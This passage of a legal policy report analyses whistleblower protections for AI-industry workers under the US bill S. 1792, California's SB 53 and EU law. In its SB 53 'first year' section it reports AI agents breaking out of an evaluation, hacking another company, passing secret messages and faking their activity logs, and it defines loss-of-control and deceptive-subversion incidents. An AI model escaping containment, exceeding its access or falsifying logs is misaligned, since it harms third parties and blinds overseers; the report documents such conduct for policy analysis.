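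Sarbanes-Oxley applies the aviation law's burdens of proof to both the complaint and the later lawsuit. S. 1792 expressly applies them only to the complaint, which may be a drafting mistake. In court, an employer could argue that the worker must meet a stricter test, since the bill forbids retaliation "because of" a report. Judges might reject this argument as contrary to the bill's purpose, but Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence.

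### The 90-day deadline before the six-year limit

Under the bill, a worker must file a complaint before she can sue, and she has 90 days from the retaliation to do so. This deadline comes from the aviation procedure, which the bill applies to complaints. The bill's longer time limits apply only to the lawsuit, which a worker may not bring more than six years after the violation, or more than three years after she knew or should have known the relevant facts, and never after ten years.

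Suppose the bill is law and a developer dismisses an engineer on March 1 for reporting to Congress. Her complaint is due by May 30. If she waits until June 15, she normally loses the claim, because she cannot sue without first filing a valid complaint. OSHA excuses late complaints only in limited circumstances, for example when a worker filed on time but with the wrong agency.

If she files on May 20 instead, she could go to court after November 16, once 180 days have passed. She could still lose that right before then. If OSHA rejects her complaint on August 28, for example, and she does not object within 30 days, the rejection becomes final and she cannot take the case to court. If she does object, the department is unlikely to finish a hearing and issue a final decision by mid-November.

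The long time limits for suing nearly match those in Dodd-Frank, where they make more sense because a worker can go straight to court. Combined with the Sarbanes-Oxley sequence of complaint first, then lawsuit, they mainly help a worker who complains within 90 days and then waits years to sue.

The 90-day deadline is hardest on former employees. A developer might privately warn another company against hiring one of them, which the bill would forbid as blacklisting, but she may not learn of it until a year later. A deadline that runs from the day she could reasonably have discovered the retaliation would solve this. Extending the deadline to 180 days, as under Sarbanes-Oxley, would give other workers more time to find a lawyer.

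A worker who misses the federal deadline may still have a claim under state law. S. 1792 contains no clause displacing state whistleblower laws, so an employee in New York could still use section 740, which allows two years to sue.

### What double back pay would be worth

A worker who wins her case would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. The bill also allows any other appropriate remedy. It does not provide for punitive damages or a reward.

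Suppose the engineer earned $300,000 a year and was out of her job for 18 months. She lost $450,000 in salary but earned $150,000 from other work, which courts normally deduct. Her back pay is therefore $300,000, and the bill would double it to $600,000.

She would also have received shares worth $450,000 during those 18 months, as more of her equity vested. The bill does not mention equity, so the result depends on how a court classifies it:

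| Treatment of the equity | Doubled back pay | Separate damages | Total before interest and legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of back pay | $1,500,000 | None | $1,500,000 |
| A compensatory loss | $600,000 | $450,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Not recoverable | $600,000 | None | $600,000 |

Her lawyer could reasonably argue for the first result because AI companies pay employees with equity, and she would have earned these shares by staying. The company would reply that back pay means wages and ordinary benefits, and that nobody can reliably value shares that do not trade on an exchange.

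Equity that had vested before the dismissal would be harder to count as back pay. If the company cancelled it, she would lose something she already owned, rather than pay she missed while out of work. She could claim its value as compensatory damages, but that amount probably wouldn't be doubled. The vested equity that Kokotajlo risked was worth far more than the doubled salary in this example, so double back pay may do little to deter the kind of threat that OpenAI's former employees faced.

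Doubling back pay also does little for a researcher who quickly finds another job at the same salary, because she has almost no back pay to double. Damages for lost equity could matter more to people whom rival companies are eager to hire, and a bill that expressly named equity would be a stronger deterrent.

### What the bill would do about exit agreements

Restrictive severance and secrecy agreements were among the main reasons Senator Grassley gave for the bill. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says they discourage employees from reporting to the federal government. Under the bill, no contract or company policy could waive a worker's rights, and no agreement could force her into arbitration before she sought relief. If the bill passed, OpenAI's arbitration agreement for applicants could not keep such a claim out of court.

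The ban would not make every clause in the OpenAI exit agreements unenforceable. A former employee could report a danger to Congress whatever she had signed, but she might still break the agreement by criticising the company in a newspaper, because the bill gives her no right to do that. OpenAI's demand for a signature would not normally have counted as retaliation either. The bill forbids only harm done because of a report, and OpenAI demanded signatures from departing employees generally, whether or not they had reported anything.

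S. 1792 also has no equivalent of the SEC's Rule 21F-17, so it would not let an agency fine a company merely for using a contract that discourages reports. A worker who stayed quiet because they believed an invalid clause was binding would never bring the case that exposed it.

Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest of the current proposals, but they argue that no proposal yet addresses every pressure that keeps AI insiders quiet. They want Congress to close the gaps with methods it has already used in other federal whistleblower laws. These methods include a rule like 21F-17 and a share of penalties like the one the SEC pays, which could offset the equity a whistleblower risks. But S. 1792 creates no penalties to share, so Congress would first have to give a regulator rules to enforce.

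### Support, and the case against the bill

The bill has wide support among whistleblower groups. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in June 2025 supporting it. Cassidy chaired the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which would normally have to consider the bill before it reached the full Senate. Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic sponsor, called the bill a critical tool for learning when AI poses a substantial danger to the public (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

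No AI company or senator is known to have published a detailed case against S. 1792, but employers could raise several objections. The bill covers almost any business that uses AI, including companies that don't help build advanced models. Judges and juries would have to decide whether a company responded "appropriately" to a danger even where no regulator has set a standard. A worker could also send details of an unrepaired security flaw to any of the 535 members of Congress, and would not have to do so confidentially.

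The last objection seems the strongest, because a careless disclosure could help someone steal the technology the bill is meant to protect. Congress could answer it by requiring secure channels for technical details while leaving workers free to give a general warning. The bill's breadth is easier to defend, because a hospital employee may be the first to notice that a model is harming patients, and an employer that does not retaliate risks little beyond the cost of answering weak claims.

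### The attempt to pass it without a vote

The bill made no formal progress for more than a year. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracker page updated in June 2026, still listed the bill's referral to Cassidy's committee as the latest action. That month, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also wrote that the amendment added protection for contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

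In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent before senators left for the election campaign, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains. The attempt evidently failed, because Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on November 5. No known Congressional Record entry or statement from Grassley's office shows who objected or why.

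In the same weeks as this attempt, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026) reported on October 1 in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. That objection does not show that a Republican also blocked Grassley's bill. Talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

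Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It is not publicly known whether the whistleblower amendment is still part of those negotiations. The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). If S. 1792 has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

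### Whether Congress would override state whistleblower rules

While the federal bill is pending, AI employees depend largely on state law, and Congress may restrict what states can do. Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state rules on the same subject. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so wider pre-emption would need an act of Congress.

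In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would impose a three-year suspension of state laws on how companies build AI models. It would keep state rules on the use of AI, as well as general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues prefer those in Grassley's bill. In a letter that month, 203 state lawmakers opposed the suspension because they expected the industry to use it in court against state laws.

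Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on July 23. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In November Trahan proposed a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by December 1.

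Published descriptions of these bills do not make clear whether state whistleblower rules would remain in force. General laws such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 probably would, because they apply to every kind of employer and do not regulate how anyone builds a model. However, the list of general laws that Saxena reports does not mention employment law, so an express exception would be safer.

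The whistleblower clauses in SB 53 are more exposed because they belong to a law about frontier AI, and Trahan's office told Saxena that federal rules would take over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A court could still read section 9(b) as leaving the clauses in place, because a ban on retaliation is not a duty of transparency, audit or incident reporting. Even then, employees could lose some protection, because SB 53 protects reports that a developer has broken the act's own safety rules, and there would be fewer violations to report if Congress overrode those rules. This would not affect the act's separate protection for reports of catastrophic risk.

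Federal opposition can also stop new state protections without a pre-emption law. A 2026 Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, but the White House told a leading state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate. The White House opposed the bill as a whole, and the whistleblower clause failed with it, as happened with a California bill in 2024.

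## California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. The new law took effect on January 1, 2026, and gave some AI employees in California the right to report certain dangers even when no law has been broken, a right they had lacked under section 1102.5.

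The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes transparency duties on companies that build the largest AI models. It also adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code, which protect employees who report dangers or breaches of those duties. Before 2026, an employee who knew that her company had misdescribed its safety work often had no law to cite, but now she usually does.

### Which companies the law covers, and what they must do

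A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

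Some duties apply to smaller frontier developers too. They must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a reasonable mistake made in good faith is not a violation.

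There is no known official list of frontier developers. On January 26, 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count was probably too low even then, because Anthropic had described itself as a frontier developer in a letter supporting the bill (reproduced in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Companies seldom publish the total of computing operations, which includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed which companies should be subject to such rules among the choices California had to make.

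This uncertainty can hurt an employee, because section 1107.1 protects her only if her employer is a frontier developer. In a dispute, she might have to prove the size of a training run from records the company keeps secret. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions and consider whether outsiders could check who meets them.

### Covered employees and everyone else

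Section 1107.1 protects only covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency duties.

Other employees have no rights under that section, but they can report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5, which protects reports that an employer has broken a state law. SB 53 expressly preserves this right. A recruiter who learns that her company hid a critical safety incident is therefore protected if she tells the Attorney General. Neither section protects her if she reports that the company's model could help someone make a pathogen, but the company has broken no rule.

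Neither section protects contractors. Some published summaries of the law are wrong about this. MultiState (2025), for example, reported that the law protects contractors as well as employees.

It is unclear how many employees the law covers. LawAI thinks the wording is broad enough to include most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to the team responsible for catastrophic risks. An engineer who protects a model's weights has a good argument for being covered, because the Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft of weights that causes loss of property. A researcher who trains models and notices a danger by chance has a weaker argument, because assessing that danger was not part of her job. Employees have to judge whether they are covered before they report a danger, and a court may disagree after they have lost their jobs.

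### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

1. giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
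2. carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin (2025) objects to the exception for the federal government, pointing out that the atomic bomb tests in Nevada were also lawful but killed and sickened people.

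The pathogen researcher in San Francisco, whom no statute protected in 2023, would now have a strong case if her employer is a frontier developer. She tests models for dangerous abilities, so she is probably a covered employee. The law lists expert-level help with a biological weapon, and an engineered disease could easily harm more than 50 people. She sent her memo to the head of research and her letter to the Attorney General, both permitted recipients. The company could still argue that anyone can find the same instructions in a library, or that the danger did not meet section 1107.1's further requirement that it be "specific and substantial".

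A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that causes death, injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

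Under section 1107.1, a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press reported in a December 2025 investigation that employees can usually report a problem only after someone is hurt, but the text of the section does not support this. Most types of critical safety incident require harm that has already happened, which has caused some confusion. The definition of a critical safety incident helps decide which employees are covered and what a company must report to the state.

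The Labor Code's definitions are also slightly wider than those in the transparency rules. They refer to any "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size, while the transparency rules refer to frontier models. A covered employee can therefore warn about a frontier developer's smaller models as well as its largest one.

### Three invented reports

In the first hypothetical report, a covered employee warns that a model could help someone release a nerve agent in an underground station. Her worst case is 49 deaths and no serious injuries, which falls below the threshold, so section 1107.1 does not protect her. LawAI notes that New York protects a report of significant harm to even one person. Such precise forecasts are rare in practice. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe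 that the risk exists. An honest estimate of between 20 and 200 victims could meet that test, although the company's lawyers would emphasize the lower figure.

LawAI worries that the difficulty of such estimates will discourage people from reporting. Another problem is that the harm must come from a single incident, so a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate events at different times might not qualify.

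The second report concerns a model that helps a criminal gang attack hospital computers. A gang member chooses each target and approves each step. This is not a catastrophic risk under the act, however many patients might die, because a human directs the attack. The answer is less certain if he gives one instruction and the model then works alone for a week while he occasionally glances at the results. A court would have to decide whether that was "meaningful" oversight.

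The third report comes from an accountant at a large developer. The company has said publicly that outside experts tested its new model, as its framework promises, but she handles the invoices and knows that it hired nobody. A developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. She isn't a covered employee under SB 53, but section 1102.5 protects her report to the Attorney General. Even if there is an innocent explanation, such as experts who worked for free, she keeps her protection as long as her belief was reasonable.

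| Subject of the report | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen that could harm thousands | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Nerve agent attack with 49 victims at most | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Cyberattack directed by a human | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| False statement about the safety framework | Protected | Protected under section 1102.5 | Not protected |

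The company is assumed to have broken no law in the table's first three cases. If it had promised in its framework to test for nerve agents and then skipped the test, any employee could report that breach, regardless of the likely number of victims. Each company writes its own framework, and the more detail it includes, the more its employees can report.

### Who may receive a report

A covered employee may go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has power to investigate or correct the problem. She may choose any of these first. "The Attorney General" almost certainly means California's, because the act lists federal authorities separately and requires the same Attorney General to report to the California Legislature, though Luskin finds the term unclear. It is harder to tell whether a member of Congress is a "federal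 authority", and Luskin and LawAI both leave that question open.

Section 1102.5 protects reports to any colleague with power to investigate, but section 1107.1 requires that the colleague also be a covered employee. A warning about catastrophic risk may therefore not be protected if it goes to an in-house lawyer or personnel officer who has no responsibility for critical safety incidents and no authority over the person reporting.

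The act does not protect disclosure to journalists or the public, even in an emergency. It also does not list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient for employees' reports of catastrophic risk, though that office receives the companies' own incident reports. LawAI calls this separation unusual. An employee who reports a breach of law to the office can still rely on section 1102.5, because the office is a government agency.

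LawAI also criticises the lack of confidentiality rules for reports to the state. Older law gives some protection, however. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, whose staff must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. Reports by covered employees are also exempt from the state's public records law.

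The Attorney General's power to act on a report is less certain. He can sue a large developer for breaching its transparency duties, but a company may create a catastrophic risk without breaking any law. LawAI finds no clear mandate for him to intervene in that case, even if the employee's report is protected. He may pass the report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security.

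### Contracts that prevent disclosure

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents her from making a report protected by section 1102.5. According to the whistleblowers who complained to the SEC, the original OpenAI exit agreements had no exception for reports to the authorities. A frontier developer that asked a covered employee to sign such an agreement today would probably break the law by asking, even if she had nothing to report.

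The ban covers only contracts that prevent protected reports, so a company can still ask an employee to promise not to criticise it in a newspaper. The act does not mention vested equity. If a company cancelled a covered employee's shares because she had written to the Attorney General, she could call that retaliation, but a threat to cancel the shares of everyone who refuses a non-disparagement agreement is harder to challenge. Unlike the federal bill, the act does not expressly cover former employees. It also does not stop companies from sending retaliation claims to arbitration.

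### The anonymous channel inside large developers

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53. Smaller frontier developers do not have to provide one, although *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert in the National Law Review, wrongly lists this as a duty of all frontier developers.

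Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. This partly meets the requests in the 2024 open letter, because a manager cannot lawfully keep a warning from the board for longer than three months. The channel does not reach regulators or independent experts.

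The word "reasonable" leaves much to the company's discretion. The company could have the channel run by its legal department, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who may later be the subject of a complaint. The act also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to do so, especially if only covered employees can use the channel and there are few of them. If a report quotes an unpublished test result that only three people have seen, the company may be able to infer that one of them wrote it.

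This makes a mismatch in the act more serious. An employee can use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or a breach, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. Suppose she hears in the canteen that a model has escaped from its test environment, sincerely believes it and reports it without checking the logs, which would have taken a minute. She has used the channel properly, but if her manager works out who she is and dismisses her, the company can argue that her belief was honest but unreasonable, which would defeat her claim. The Legislature could fix this by protecting everyone who uses the channel in good faith.

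### What an employee can win

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Section 1107.1 applies the contributing-factor test and requires the company to base its defence on "legitimate, independent reasons". The older whistleblower law applies the same kind of test to other employees' claims.

A whistleblower can ask a court for a temporary injunction before trial, for example to return her to her job. The court should issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and must weigh the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. Early relief is valuable because AI models change every few months, and a researcher who wins after three years may return to work that no longer exists. The company may still discipline the whistleblower for conduct unrelated to the claim.

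If an employee wins, the court may order the company to pay her attorney's fees. The section does not mention damages, back pay or reinstatement, and it sets no time limit for suing. LawAI assumes that an employee could recover damages because the act builds on existing Labor Code remedies. The act also allows her to combine its remedies with those in other state laws. Luskin expects litigation over what relief is available.

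The gap matters most to an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. She cannot claim damages under section 1102.5, as she could if she had reported a breach of SB 53, so she would have to persuade a court that section 1107.1 implies a right to damages. She might also bring a public-policy claim like the one in *Tameny*, since SB 53 may now supply the statute such a claim needs. No court is known to have ruled on either argument.

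SB 53 left the maximum penalty for retaliation under section 1102.5 at $10,000. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes. SB 53 allows much larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation, when a large developer hides a critical safety incident, lies about its framework or fails to follow it, but not when it retaliates. Only the Attorney General can sue for these larger penalties.

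The Attorney General may never learn of a hidden incident unless an employee reports it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, notes that the act has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and its own suspicions. Silencing the whistleblower can thus protect a company from a penalty up to 100 times larger than the one for retaliation. A lawsuit by the employee is the more serious deterrent, which is another reason it matters that the act does not mention damages.

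### Why the Legislature removed contractors

Earlier versions of the bill protected contractors and, according to the San Francisco Public Press, board members and corporate officers. The Legislature narrowed the whistleblower clauses between September 2 and September 5, 2025, little more than a week before the end of its session. According to the committee's analysis, the changes made to address opponents' concerns included removing contractors, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping independent audits. The analysis also notes that outside red-teamers and auditors have no protection as a result.

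Who asked for the change is not publicly known. Wiener's spokesman said the late amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, as the San Francisco Public Press had reported in September. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had recommended protecting contractors and other third parties.

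Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. AI companies had told Wiener's team that whistleblowers could expose trade secrets and damage their reputations. Gandhi said that if too many people had the protections, many more might use them unfairly against the companies, and that the sponsors had sought a balance. LawAI criticizes the limit but acknowledges that people whose job is to assess these risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

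Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed any special whistleblower rules for AI. They argued that existing law set a clear standard by tying protection to illegal acts, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. They also claimed that Sarbanes-Oxley already protected reports of substantial dangers to public health or safety, but that law is about fraud and securities violations. And protecting only reports of illegal acts would exclude the cases the expert group had in mind, such as a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

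Concern about trade secrets does not justify excluding contractors, because SB 53 does not protect publication. A contractor's report would go to a government office or to someone inside the company, and the Legislature could have exempted it from the public records law, as it did employees' reports. The need for well-informed reports does not justify the exclusion either, since a freelance red-teamer who spends months attacking a model may know more about its dangers than the employee who manages her contract. That need is a better argument against protecting every employee, though an unfounded report already fails the "reasonable cause" test.

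Some early supporters were disappointed. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. She overstates the burden, since the act requires only reasonable cause, but a worried employee may well read it the same way. Luskin thinks the act's definitions are so demanding that courts will dismiss many valid claims. She prefers the federal bill, which covers contractors and sets no minimum for deaths or financial damage.

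### The first year

The earliest known public allegation that a company violated SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project, in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, which only have to choose their own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it.

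That month, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that his office was already investigating xAI over sexualised images made without people's consent. That investigation is unrelated to SB 53. Official guidance on the law was slow to appear. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the Office of Emergency Services at first had only contact details on its website and no formal system for incident reports. Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported.

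SB 53 faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and hacked the company Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The loss of control did not count by itself because nobody is known to have been killed or injured. The closest category was deception, since the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

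The law would have protected an OpenAI employee who told the Attorney General that the company was wrong not to file a report, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that the incident qualified, even if the state disagreed. The faked logs would have helped her case. A covered employee who warned before the hack would have had a weaker case. She could have pointed to a model that might evade its developer's control, but she would also have needed grounds to expect more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

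Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI, which had opposed that bill, called for a stronger SB 53 after the hack. By early September Bonta had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the hack. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item relaying a Politico report, mentions consumer protection, data security and privacy law, but not SB 53.

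As of December 2026, the Attorney General is not known to have brought a case under SB 53. It is unclear whether any employee has sued under section 1107.1, and a claim that went to arbitration or settled early might never become public.

From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary, without names, of the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. The summary will be the first official evidence of how much these employees use the law. The act does not require it to include reports made only inside a company or reports that other employees made under section 1102.5.

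## Europe and Britain, from the 2019 directive to the changes of 2026

The European Union has one whistleblower law for many industries, and it later brought AI under that law. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, so an employee in Dublin or Paris normally relies on Irish or French law. EU Monitor's *Directive 2019/1937* (2019) gives December 17, 2021 as the main deadline for those laws, though several states missed it. The directive sets minimum standards, according to the European Parliament's *Protection of persons reporting on breaches of Union law*, and states may protect people further.

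### Whom the directive protects

The directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. A whistleblower's colleagues and relatives are protected too if they could suffer at work because of the report. The freelance red-teamer whom SB 53 leaves out would be covered in any member state.

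According to eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*, the directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, including financial services, product safety and transport safety. A breach can be an act that plainly violates the rules or one that defeats their purpose, and a worker may report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, but her motive doesn't matter.

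### Reporting inside, outside and in public

A worker may report through her employer's internal channel or go straight to a public authority. States should encourage her to try the internal channel first if it can deal with the problem and she does not fear retaliation, but she keeps her protection if she skips it. The company must acknowledge her report within seven days and give her feedback within three months. The Art of Service's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* lists the same deadlines. An authority must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

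The directive also protects some disclosures to the press and the public, which neither SB 53 nor the pending federal bill does. A worker may go public if she has reported to an authority, whether or not she reported internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes the breach could be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

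These conditions are more precise than the 2024 open letter's test of whether other processes had "failed", because an authority's silence after three months is easy to prove. An employee who relies on imminent danger takes a bigger risk, because a court may later find her belief unreasonable, and she would then lose her protection after making her disclosure public.

### The reversed burden of proof

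A worker who sues has to show that she made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court must then presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it had duly justified grounds. The worker therefore needs less evidence than under the American contributing-factor test. The engineer in the earlier example relied on her manager's note to link her report to her low score, but in Europe she would not need it. But the directive does not require the employer's proof to be "clear and convincing", so national courts decide how much evidence the employer needs.

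No contract, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes, can waive these rights. A worker may also reveal a trade secret if she meets the directive's conditions and reasonably believes she must do so to expose the breach. An exit agreement like OpenAI's could not stop a former employee from reporting a breach to an authority, but the directive does not give her a general right to criticise the company.

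### Article 87 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and general-purpose models. Article 87 applies the 2019 directive to reports of infringements of the act. Most of the act applies from August 2, 2026, and it sets no separate date for Article 87. The Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but is not known to have changed the date for Article 87.

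The postponement still affects whistleblowers indirectly. An employee can report only breaches of duties that bind her employer or will very soon, so she has less to report about high-risk systems until their rules apply.

Before August 2026, employees of AI developers had to fit their concerns into one of the areas of law the directive already covered. A researcher who found that her company had trained a model on medical records without permission could rely on data protection law. One who found that a model helped people make pathogens could try product safety law, but it is doubtful whether that law treats a general-purpose model as a product. The act's duties for such models began to apply in August 2025, so for a year employees who reported breaches of those duties had no clear protection under the directive.

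The pathogen researcher now has a better case in Europe. The act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable models, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. If she reasonably believes that her employer is releasing a model without adequate safeguards, she can report a breach of that duty without having to predict 50 victims.

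The directive does not cover dangers that break no rule. A company may comply fully with the act and still have a dangerous model, or it may use the model only in its own laboratory, where it is less clear how far the act applies. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, recommends in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that AI laws specifically protect reports of catastrophic risks and of dangers to public safety, health and national security. S. 1792 comes closer to this than the directive does because it covers some lawful dangers.

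Some national laws also list the EU acts they cover one by one. If a state has not added the AI Act to its list, an employer might argue that the national law does not cover a report of a breach of that Act. The argument may well fail, because courts must interpret national law in line with EU law as far as they can, but the employee could wait years for a court to decide.

### The AI Office's tool and the code of practice

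The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously in any official EU language. The tool encrypts each report and lets the office ask questions and send updates without learning who wrote it. Until August 2026, users had to rely mainly on anonymity for protection. Since then, a worker who uses the tool keeps her right to sue, because the directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national authorities.

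Specialists can read technical evidence sent through the AI Office's tool, which California's Attorney General may not be able to offer. But the AI Office cannot reinstate a worker who loses her job. A worker who suffers retaliation has to go to a national court, and one employed in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law even if her report concerned a breach in Europe. There is no known public count of the reports the tool has received.

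In July 2025 the Commission also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies that sign it can use to show that they comply with the act. In its safety chapter, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". According to the code, signs of such a culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, the company telling workers about its whistleblower policy every year, and the company not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. The code counts negative evaluations and a hostile working environment as retaliation.

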